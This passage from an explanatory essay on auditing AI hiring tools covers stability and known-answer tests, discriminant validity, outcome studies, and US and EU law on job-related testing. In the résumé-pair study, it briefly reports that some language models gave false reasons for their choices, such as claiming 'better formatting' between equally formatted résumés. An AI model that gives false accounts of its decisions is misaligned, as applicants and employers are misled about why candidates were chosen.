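rating = what the person brings to every team + how the person does in this particular team + error.

Traditional testing treats the middle part as error, whereas Aizenberg and colleagues think it is often what matters most. If the three parts accounted for 20, 60 and 20 percent of the variation, even a perfect measure of the first part, what people bring to every team, would have a correlation of only √0.2, or about 0.45, with their ratings in any one team. If the first part accounted for 80 percent, a single score would be quite informative. The proportions may well differ between traits such as teamwork and punctuality.

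They could reply that this test assumes what it is meant to check, because it treats ratings from different teams as ratings of the same thing. The reply is fair if "teamwork" means something quite different in each place. It is weaker against an employer who only wants to know how supervisors in one warehouse will rate new packers, since the setting is then fixed. However, that employer has a forecast for one warehouse and should not call it a measure of teamwork in general.

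Aizenberg and colleagues admit that the alternative, conversation, takes more time and money, and that people also make unfounded assumptions about each other. Pymetrics' clients received an average of 2,404 applications per position, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so half an hour with each applicant would take one interviewer about 30 working weeks. The manager who listens to Paul also assumes that she can judge from his story how he will behave in her team. An auditor could write that assumption down too, and compare her predictions with what happens.

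## Which tests can show that a premise is false?

Anyone with an account on a hiring product can run some useful tests in an afternoon, while others require several years of an employer's records. The quick tests are a sensible place to start, because a knowledge claim depends on all of its premises and fails if even one is clearly shown to be false. Passing a test doesn't establish the claim, since the same premise could fail another test and other premises could still be false.

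### The same person twice

In a stability test, an auditor submits the same person's information twice, changing something that shouldn't matter, and compares the scores. Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic and Crystal this way with 94 participants. They varied the résumé's file format, the kind of document (a résumé or a LinkedIn profile), whether the résumé linked to the person's LinkedIn profile, and the date. For each change, they correlated the two sets of scores. They treated a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the standard to aim for.

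Both products performed poorly. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on whether it was submitted as plain text or as a PDF. Humantic seemed to link people's documents to other data about them, often incorrectly, and to keep using those links.

A minimum of 0.90 may sound strict, but lower figures have real costs for applicants. Suppose a tool's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the cutoff is 60, and one applicant would average 65 if she took the test many times. The typical error in a single score is

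15 × √(1 − reliability),

which is 3.4 points at a reliability of 0.95, 4.7 points at 0.90 and 7.5 points at 0.75. If the errors follow a bell curve, she will fall below the cutoff by bad luck 7, 15 or 25 percent of the time.

Landers gives an even lower average retest correlation, 0.72, for HireVue's video interviews. But those candidates gave new answers about five weeks later, and some had probably improved. When an auditor only saves a résumé in another format, nothing about the person has changed, so the correlation should be close to 1.

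An auditor who checks only the correlation can also miss a problem. If a tool adds 10 points to every PDF, the order of candidates stays the same within each format and the correlation is perfect. But an employer who receives both formats and rejects everyone below 60 will still treat people differently depending on how they saved their files. The auditor therefore has to compare the scores themselves as well as the rankings.

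Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Think of each score as a stable part plus random error, with reliability being the share of the variation that comes from the stable part. Then

correlation of score with outcome = correlation of stable part with outcome × √reliability.

A score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.25 therefore caps the correlation at 0.5, and a reliability of zero makes it zero. But even perfect reliability does not show that the stable part of the score is related to the outcome.

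Reliability figures can mislead. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025, revised 2026) gave fictitious résumés to 13 versions of eight AI chatbots, three times each, and asked for ratings from 1 to 100. Webster measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated ratings match exactly. Ten versions reached 0.75 and three reached 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three, yet its ratings of one underqualified résumé had a standard deviation of almost 30 percent of their average. Grok 3 scored only 0.08, although it hardly changed its ratings of identical résumés.

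These results look contradictory because the measure compares how much ratings vary between repeats with how much they vary between résumés. A program that gives nearly every résumé the same rating will score poorly even if its ratings are very consistent, while one whose ratings differ widely between résumés can score well even if they change considerably between repeats.

Changing the file format can't alter a résumé's content, but rewording an interview answer can, which makes automated interviews harder to test. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a language model write standard, conversational and concise versions of interview answers that were supposed to contain the same evidence of competence. In an early round, a scoring program made the same recommendation for all three versions in 23 of 27 groups. A second program, which looked for evidence on each criterion, did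 so in 25. For a question about duplicate orders, the second program advanced one version of the answer and rejected the other two.

In the final round of AI-assisted annotation, only 46 of 72 groups counted as truly equivalent. An auditor who assumed that every rewording was equivalent might have blamed the program for responding to real differences.

Alsayed also tried withholding recommendations when equivalent versions did not all receive the same one. In the final round, this rule withheld 11 more recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgements. Those judgements also came largely from AI, so they are a weak standard of correctness. Still, instability seems more useful as evidence against a scoring method as a whole than as a guide to which scores are wrong.

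### Résumés with a known answer

A stability test works even when no one knows the right score. Résumé screening allows a more demanding test, because an auditor can write the résumés and decide in advance who is better qualified.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 186 job advertisements. They used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications and to write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They made weaker candidates by removing one, two or three requirements at random, and stronger ones by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, they reworded one résumé and gave the two copies different signals of race or sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The program under test received the two résumés in random order and could choose either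 candidate or abstain.

Write *P*(*a*, *b*) for the program's choice between two candidates and ⊥ for abstaining. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In a set *S* of unequal pairs, *c*⁺ is the better candidate and *c*⁻ the weaker one, and

criterion validity = (1/|*S*|) Σ 1[*P*(*c*⁺, *c*⁻) = *c*⁺].

In a set *E* of equal pairs, with candidates *a* and *b*,

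discriminant validity = (1/|*E*|) Σ 1[*P*(*a*, *b*) = ⊥].

Criterion validity here is the share of unequal pairs in which the program picks the better candidate, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. (Psychologists usually reserve "criterion validity" for agreement with an outside outcome such as job performance. Castleman and colleagues compare the program's choice with the job advertisement.)

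The table gives some of their results for software engineering jobs, averaged over differences of one, two and three qualifications.

| Model | Unequal pairs: picks the better candidate | Unequal pairs: abstains | Equal pairs: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
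| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |

An auditor needs to measure both how often a model picks the better candidate in unequal pairs and how often it abstains in equal ones. A program that always abstains gets a perfect score on equal pairs but zero on unequal ones, while a coin toss gets zero on equal pairs and about 50 percent on unequal ones. Nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's errors were abstentions. Gemma 3 12B recognised better candidates almost as well as the best model, but it also chose someone in most equal pairs. Models sometimes gave false reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when both résumés had similar formatting.

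Small differences were harder to detect. Across all the jobs in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 99 percent of pairs that differed by three qualifications. When they differed by one, it did so in 87 percent of the pairs that Claude wrote and 93 percent of those that Gemini wrote. Real applicants for competitive jobs probably often differ by this little. Scores also fell by about nine percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real résumés from Reddit.

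Newer models have superseded all of these models. Larger and more recent models generally did better in the study, so current ones may well make fewer mistakes, but an employer would have to rerun the test to find out. The method suits repeat testing because auditors can generate new pairs from new advertisements, which no model can have seen in training.

The test does not check the important premise that the requirements in a job advertisement matter for the work, because it uses those requirements to determine which candidate is better. If an employer demands a degree that is useless for the work, a program that always prefers graduates gets a perfect score. The test also leaves out difficult comparisons, such as two extra years of experience against a missing certificate, because the better candidate in each pair has every relevant qualification of the weaker one and at least one more.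 Castleman and colleagues call their measures necessary but not sufficient for validity.

In a simpler test of competence, Webster had each chatbot rate three résumés against three different jobs. The résumés belonged to a finance manager, a human resources (HR) manager and a call-centre team manager at a bank. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR manager 83, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. The share of the variation in ratings that came from whether a résumé matched the job ranged from 79 percent for GPT-4o to zero for Grok 3.

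In another test, Webster sent résumés from two unqualified service workers for a job as finance director. One was well written but showed no finance experience. The other used finance terms in irrelevant places, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the first résumé 15 and the second 92. A reasoning model from Mistral scored them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o rated both poorly and described the second as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience.

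When Webster changed only the names on the finance and HR résumés to suggest different races and sexes, Grok 3's average ratings stayed the same. Grok 3 would have seemed the fairest program in the study to an auditor who looked only at those results. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Grok 3 is a real counterpart to the random tool that passes a disparate-impact audit, although three résumés and one set of instructions are a narrow basis for judging any chatbot.

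Known-answer tests work for résumés because the relevant facts are on the page. They are much harder to apply to the hypothetical trustworthiness tool. An auditor can make equal pairs by filming one person giving the same answer under different lighting. But to make an unequal pair, the auditor would have to know which of two people is more trustworthy, and only a separate record of their conduct can show that.

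### Software that looks for candidates

Some newer products find candidates as well as rank them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on recruitment software, going back to 2006. They define a recruiting agent as a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as databases or web search, and adapts its next step to what it finds. One set of tests for such agents, xbench, includes 50 real headhunting tasks.

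A good result on those tasks shows that an agent can find people who fit a description. It doesn't test the separate premise that people who fit the description are good workers. The final shortlist also doesn't reveal errors made earlier in the search. An agent may miss a qualified person, combine the careers of two people with the same name, or rely on an outdated page. If the search misses someone, later ranking can't add them. Humantic's linking errors were an early sign of these problems, since even a sound inference goes wrong when the evidence belongs to someone else.

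The auditor therefore needs a log of each step. Zhao and Wei recommend that systems mark every statement about a candidate as supported, contradicted or unknown, and link each résumé claim to its source passage. If a résumé doesn't mention a work permit, the system would then mark the candidate's permit status as unknown instead of treating the omission as a reason to reject them.

When an agent searches the open web for candidates, auditors can't calculate what share of all suitable people it found, because nobody has a complete list of them. In a closed database, auditors can adapt the known-answer test by planting fictitious candidates who meet the requirements and counting how many the agent retrieves.

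### Does the score predict something else better?

A score may be stable and respond to the right words but still measure the wrong quality. Coston proposes a test of discriminant validity for this problem. It requires the system's scores for a sample of real people, along with facts about those people.

The auditor first chooses at least one permissible outcome, a reasonable stand-in for what the system should predict. For the trustworthiness tool, this might be a clean disciplinary record after a year. The auditor also chooses an impermissible outcome, such as being under 30, and then tests whether the score predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. Some connection between the score and age is acceptable, since age and conduct may be related.

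1. Calibrate. On a separate part of the data, the auditor converts scores into probabilities, once for each outcome. A score of 80 might become a 67 percent chance of a clean record and an 86 percent chance of being under 30. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve.
2. Compute losses. A loss measures how wrong a prediction was for one person. The log loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. It is zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.
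3. Compare. For each person, the auditor subtracts the permissible loss from the impermissible loss. A positive difference means that the score did better on the permissible outcome. If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks all the losses for each person instead.
4. Test. The auditor checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain.

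In an invented example with six applicants, four have clean records and four are under 30, so neither outcome is easier to guess.

| Applicant | Probability given to the true record | Loss | Probability given to the true age group | Loss | Difference | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.27 | −2 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.15 | −0.96 | −6 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.34 | −0.12 | −1 |
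| D | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.84 | +0.28 | +3 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.47 | −4 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −5 |

The last column ranks the differences by size and restores their signs. The signed ranks add up to −15, where the possible range is −21 to +21. If the score predicted both outcomes equally well, a total at least this high would occur 95 percent of the time. The auditor therefore has no evidence that the tool predicts conduct better than it predicts age, and the result is "indiscriminant".

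Now suppose a better tool produces the same table with every sign reversed. It predicts conduct better than age for five of the six applicants, and its total is +15. Chance would produce a total that high 8 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. This result is therefore also labeled "indiscriminant", even though this tool mostly detected conduct and the first mostly detected age.

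Coston therefore treats an indiscriminant result as inconclusive, because the test limits the risk of passing a bad tool but not the risk of failing to recognise a good one. The first remedy is to collect more data, and developers need to rethink the task only if the result persists. To refute the vendor's claim, an auditor would have to run the test in the other direction and show that the score predicts age significantly better than conduct.

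Coston applied the method to records of US law students. The main model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones were gender and race. Gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and the best predicted for only 2.4 percent, so the model passed. When Coston repeated the comparison with race, race was the best predicted outcome for 91 percent of students, and neither the model nor a version trained to hide race passed.

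The 91 percent result for race is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data divided students into white and non-white, and 93 percent were white. After calibration, a score that contained no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. The loss for race would be 0.07 for each white student, while the loss for grades would be 0.69 for every student. The score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades for 93 percent of students. Calibration corrects for scores that are on the wrong scale, but it doesn't correct for a lopsided outcome being easier to guess.

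Another of Coston's figures does support the concern about race. If you pick one white and one non-white student at random, the model gives the white student the higher score 89 percent of the time. It gives a student with above-median first-year grades a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. These comparisons do not depend on how common each group is. The version trained to hide race is harder to judge because its scores correlated only weakly with race (0.10, compared with 0.39 for the main model). An auditor could reduce the problem by measuring how much a score improves on guessing from the base rate.

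A pass also has limits. The law school model's pass on gender rules out one rival explanation, but it does not rule out family income or any other untested quality. The value of a pass also depends on the permissible outcome being a good one. Coston tested COMPAS scores with re-arrest as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. The result narrowly missed the required significance level, at 0.0255 against 0.025. A pass would have shown that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race, but re-arrest might still be a poor measure of crime.

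The COMPAS data also left out defendants who had not been free to reoffend, even though courts use the scores to assess people they go on to detain. Employers have the same problem with rejected applicants, because they can't see how those people would have performed in the job.

### Following people into the job

An employer can check predictive validity by recording applicants' scores and later comparing them with job performance. In the best design, nobody who hires or supervises these people sees the scores. If the scores influence hiring, the people left to study are no longer typical of the applicants.

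Suppose a company hires only high scorers and finds a correlation of 0.20 between score and performance. The low scorers are missing, so the scores of those hired cover a narrow range, which usually weakens a correlation. Statisticians call this range restriction and have a standard correction for it:

*r*(applicants) = *u* · *r* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If applicants' scores are twice as spread out as those of the people hired, *u* = 2 and the corrected correlation is 0.38.

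The correction is reasonable if the company chose people by the score alone and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. But with 50 employees, a correlation of 0.20 could be due to chance, and the formula enlarges a chance correlation as much as a real one. An auditor should therefore ask for the uncorrected figure too.

Real employers seldom choose by one score, which can distort the results more seriously. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. Half score high on the trustworthiness tool, half do well on a work sample, and the two results are unrelated. Everyone who does well on the sample would be a good worker, and nobody else would, so the tool's score doesn't help predict who would be one. The company hires anyone who does well on either measure.

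| | Good work sample | Poor work sample |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 250 hired, all good workers | 250 hired, none good workers |
| Low score | 250 hired, all good workers | 250 rejected |

Among the people hired, 50 percent of the high scorers are good workers, compared with 100 percent of the low scorers, so a worthless score looks harmful. It could just as easily look useful if the only low scorers hired were the manager's incompetent relatives.

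An employer can avoid this problem by hiring some people without regard to their scores. That can be expensive, particularly when the outcome is rare. Suppose the vendor claims that 4 percent of low scorers and 2 percent of high scorers will steal or falsify records. The employer would have to follow about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large retailer could do this, but most companies could not, so vendors may have to pool results from several clients and check that the jobs are similar enough.

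Counting rejected applicants as bad workers is one of the mistakes that Zhao and Wei say a good evaluation has to prevent. If a company's old system rejected people for their faces and a new model learns to label those people as failures, the new model will appear to predict failure very well.

The measure of performance can be wrong as well. Random errors in supervisors' ratings make real relationships look weaker. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.40 × √0.5, or 0.28. Bias in the ratings can also make a score seem to predict performance when it doesn't. Suppose a supervisor's rating depends equally on how well someone works and on the impression she makes, and that the two are unrelated. A face-reading score that correlates 0.6 with the impression and not at all with the work will correlate 0.6/√2, or 0.42, with the rating.

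That is close to the average of 0.47 in the HireVue studies that Landers reviewed. Nothing shows that HireVue's result arose this way, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing how the studies measured performance.

Employers can use records that depend less on opinion, such as cash shortages or errors found in stock checks. Even these may be biased. If security guards know the scores and search low scorers' bags more often, they will catch more low scorers stealing, even if high scorers steal just as often.

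A well-designed experiment can settle some questions and still leave others open. Zhao and Wei describe a recent study by Jabarian and Henkel in which a recruitment company randomly assigned applicants, mostly for entry-level service jobs, to be interviewed by a person, to be interviewed by an AI voice system, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Among the 53,660 applicants who were not given a choice, AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 18 percent more staying at least a month.

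Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the AI interviews. The evidence on performance is more limited because the company had records for only some of the people hired. Those records showed no significant difference. The experiment compared two ways of conducting an interview, so it did not test whether any automated score measures what its makers claim.

Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Most of the technical work in Zhao and Wei's review tests how well software matches people with jobs or ranks a list. One system for ranking candidates raised a measure of clicks and responses by 17 percent in a live trial, and another was used for 17 months on 41,390 jobs. These results suggest that recruiters found the software useful, but they don't show whether it found better workers. An audit of public employment services had about 497,000 records of candidates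 and vacancies, but it lacked the employers' data on later outcomes that would have shown whether the selections were good.

### Matching tests to links

None of these tests directly examines the first two links in the trustworthiness tool's chain, that a face shows a feeling and that the feeling marks a lasting trait. Testing those links requires a separate record of what people felt or did, as in the research on faces and emotion. An outcome study can also help evaluate the last link, the decision to reject, by showing how many good workers a cutoff would exclude.

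| Test | What the auditor needs | Link it can break | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | An account with the product | The score captures a lasting trait | The score changes with the file format or the lighting |
| Known-answer pairs | An account and a job description | The score captures the relevant qualifications | The program often picks the weaker candidate, or chooses between equals |
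| Step-by-step check of an agent | Logs of its searches and sources | The evidence concerns the right person | The agent merges two people's records |
| Discriminant validity | Scores and facts about a large sample of people | The score captures this trait and not another | The score predicts age clearly better than honest conduct, after allowing for base rates |
| Outcome study | Performance records, ideally for people hired regardless of score | The trait, as the tool scores it, predicts job performance | Low scorers work as well as high scorers in a large study |
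| Comparison of faces with feelings or conduct | Volunteers and an independent record | The face shows a state, or the state indicates a trait | Uneasy and calm people make the same faces, or uneasy people are no less honest |

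## Does the law ask whether a system's premises are true?

Under US employment law, an employer may have to prove that a hiring test is related to the job, but usually only after someone has proved that the test disadvantages a protected group. If a worthless test rejects every group at the same rate, the employer may never have to defend it. Other laws address a test's premise more directly, by banning a kind of test or by penalising vendors for false claims about their products.

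### Disparity first, relevance second

This order of proof goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for many of its jobs. Both requirements kept out Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones. Employees who had met neither requirement kept doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because neither requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance".

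*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, and Congress wrote the rule from *Griggs* into the statute in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
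2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages this, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

If the imaginary trustworthiness tool passed 28.5 percent of women and 30 percent of men, a rejected woman who sued would almost certainly fail at the first step. The court would have no reason to consider even conclusive evidence that faces reveal nothing about honesty. If the tool passed 15 percent of women and 25 percent of men, the same evidence could win her the case. New York City's Local Law 144 does not test the tool's premise either, since its audits only count who advances.

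An employer can therefore stay legally safe by using either a test that works or one that gives equal results. For a software vendor, the second is often cheaper, because engineers can adjust a model until its results are nearly equal across groups, as HireVue does. After that, Title VII gives the vendor's customers little reason to find out whether the test works.

Employers can't get the same protection by evening out the numbers later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave a written test that 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80 percent of white candidates. It then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that Black employees who had failed the test could still sue over it. When an employer uses several tools in a row, applicants can challenge any one of them if they can isolate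 its effect.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (1990), an employer has to justify a test that screens out even one person because of a disability. Unlike most applicants, someone whose facial paralysis lowered her trustworthiness score could demand proof that the test was job-related without collecting statistics about other people.

### What counts as proof

For cases that do reach the second step, the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe three kinds of acceptable evidence.

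Criterion-related validity means that data show the test predicts or correlates with important parts of people's behaviour at work. The employer might compare trustworthiness scores with later records of theft. Content validity means that the test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validity means that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

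The Guidelines rule out relying on content validity for tests of traits such as personality and judgement, so an employer could not use it to defend the trustworthiness tool. To claim construct validity, the employer would need evidence that the score measures trustworthiness and that trustworthiness is related to important behaviour at work. This requirement is the closest US discrimination law comes to examining a knowledge claim.

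But the employer can choose criterion-related validity instead, which does not require proving the theory behind the test. If an employer showed that photo-based personality scores predicted who stayed in the job, the test might well meet this standard, even if the scores did not measure personality. The Guidelines generally treat a test as related to performance when the correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the employer must also consider whether the test is useful enough to justify its effects.

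The Guidelines do not let an employer establish a test's validity by relying on its reputation, on sales literature or testimonials, or on "assumptions of validity based on a procedure's name or descriptive labels". A vendor therefore cannot show that a score measures trustworthiness by calling it a trustworthiness score. These rules would be very useful against much of the marketing for hiring software if they applied to every test, but the Guidelines require no validity study where a test has no adverse impact.

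### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It also proposed a much easier test of job-relatedness. An employer would only need to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures would be "presumptively job-related", and only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability.

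The Office's main reason is that the existing rules push employers to decide by race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results will track its results by race and change its decisions to make them more equal. The Office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. In the Office's view, the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, so a disparity should count only as a clue to hidden intent to discriminate. The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a voting-rights law in a similar way.

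The Office also objects to the burden of validation. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. The Office argues that these requirements discourage employers from trying new methods and are beyond what typical employers can understand.

The emphasis on intent is the most important change for systems built on false premises. As courts have usually read *Griggs*, an employer whose useless test has a disparate impact loses even if it sincerely believed the test worked. But if a disparity matters only as a sign of hidden discrimination, an employer that used the tool because it sincerely believed a mistaken theory about faces has an innocent explanation, which becomes a reason to excuse the employer.

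"Plausible" is also a low standard for a knowledge claim, because a premise can be plausible to most employers and still be false. The Office does not discuss face-reading or AI. An applicant could argue that no reasonable person would connect eyebrow movements with honesty, although the Dutch survey on physiognomy found that plenty of reasonable people believe something similar.

The Office of Legal Counsel's list of presumptively job-related practices includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, which are close to the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office addresses this by pointing to signs of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make the company's motives look bad, but the Supreme Court accepted that there was no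 discriminatory intent and said that its absence did not make the tests lawful.

### The former officials' reply

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argued that Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, so it has never covered only intentional discrimination. They said the Office had relied on one justice's separate opinion in *Ricci* and had offered no evidence that the law forces employers to decide by race. They added that *Callais* concerned the deliberate drawing of voting districts by race, which is very different from a hiring test. They also warned that the new standard seemed designed to let employers use unvalidated AI screening tools.

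*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case brought under the old standard. Stan Koch & Sons, a trucking company, rejected women as drivers because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. The company paid $500,000 in 2021 to settle the EEOC's lawsuit. Burrows calls disparate-impact law one of the few legal incentives to ensure that automated hiring systems "actually work as advertised".

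Under disparate-impact law, a company has to justify a system's premises only if the system produces unequal results. If the trucking test had rejected as many capable men as women, the EEOC would have had no disparate-impact case, and the company could have kept using a test it could not justify.

The former officials probably have the better argument about the statute's wording. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 partly to reverse a Supreme Court decision that had required applicants to prove that an employer's practice lacked a business justification. Presuming that every selection procedure is job-related returns much of that burden to applicants. The Office cites decisions that read "necessary" to mean merely useful, so its reading has some support, but it leaves the employer very little to prove.

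The government's point about incentives is stronger. Vendors that tune their models to shrink group differences are responding to a law that makes those differences the first question. Requiring evidence of job-relatedness for every test, whatever its results, would also remove that pressure, because employers would gain nothing at the first step by adjusting the numbers. The Office would presumably object to the cost. That objection has some force for a small company with a simple interview, but less for a vendor that sells one product to hundreds of employers and could spread the cost of a study among them.

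### Where the changes stand

According to Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts and cannot amend Title VII. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, where the Office sees less of a conflict because age, unlike race, is not a "suspect class" in constitutional law. The opinion's direct effect on federal enforcement may be small, since a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate-impact claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Economists who run audits for employers told Bloomberg that fewer new clients had requested audits in recent years.

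The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations on federal hiring by an interim rule, which took effect on 31 July 2026 according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule. It still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job, whether or not there is a group disparity. A federal agency that wanted to use the trustworthiness tool would therefore have to show from the start that the tool is connected with the job, but it would no longer have the Guidelines' detailed account of how to do so.

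For private employers, the Guidelines were still in place in early December 2026. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding them, effective January 2027. By October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation records, but the EEOC must take public comments on it first.

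Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the standard method of proving that a test is job-related, but employers facing private lawsuits would still have to prove it. National Law Review notes that courts might keep using the Guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research on testing and earlier Supreme Court decisions. An employer that throws away its validation studies now could later need them in court.

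The Supreme Court has taken a school admissions case that may affect how judges treat group disparities. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say that the admissions policy of four selective middle schools was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the claim because Asian American applicants were still doing well compared with their share of the applicants. On 19 October 2026 the justices agreed to decide whether a group in this position must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). They had not ruled by early December. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could affect employment. But the case is about how to prove intent, and neither answer would require an employer to show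 that a test works.

### Banning lie detectors at work

Congress took a different approach to lie detectors. In 1983, its Office of Technology Assessment reported very little scientific evidence that polygraphs were valid for screening job applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 then barred most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone who refuses. A worker who sues has to show that the employer requested or used the test, not that it was wrong about her or harder on women than on men.

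The Act covers more than polygraphs. Its definition of a lie detector includes a voice stress analyser or any "similar device" whose results are used to give a diagnostic opinion about someone's honesty. Software that scores trustworthiness from a webcam recording seems to fit this description quite well, but federal courts have largely not tested this. The lawsuits over HireVue interviews do not settle the question, because they relied on a Massachusetts law. A vendor might also argue that its software measures a lasting trait, not the honesty of any particular answer.

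The Act does not ban every test that claims to measure honesty. Federal regulations exclude from the ban written tests in which applicants answer questions about matters such as theft, even if a machine scores them. Written tests may have better evidence behind them than the devices the Act bans, but an employer does not have to show this to use one.

The exemptions are also hard to explain by science alone. Government employers are exempt, and private employers can use polygraphs, under conditions, to investigate a theft and for some jobs in security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs. If polygraphs can't identify dishonest applicants, they won't work any better on security guards. Congress seems to have weighed the poor evidence against how badly certain employers wanted the test.

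### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission states in its guidelines on banned practices that it covers recruitment. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

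Recital 44, an introductory passage of the Act, gives the reasons for the ban. It refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It lists their main faults as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Psychologists also used reliability, specificity and generalisability as standards when they reviewed the evidence on faces and emotions. Few laws give a weak scientific claim so explicitly as a reason for a ban.

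Recital 44 also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers and the intrusiveness of the systems. These reasons explain better than the science does why the ban is limited to work and education. A scowl is no more reliable as a sign of anger in a shop than in an office, but a shopper can usually walk out more easily than an employee. Outside work and education, companies may still sell software that infers emotions, subject to other rules in the Act. Border authorities may use polygraphs and similar tools as "high-risk" systems, so a successor to the iBorderCtrl project would not necessarily be illegal.

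The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission reads the safety part narrowly, so the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress among office staff. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an employer may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep.

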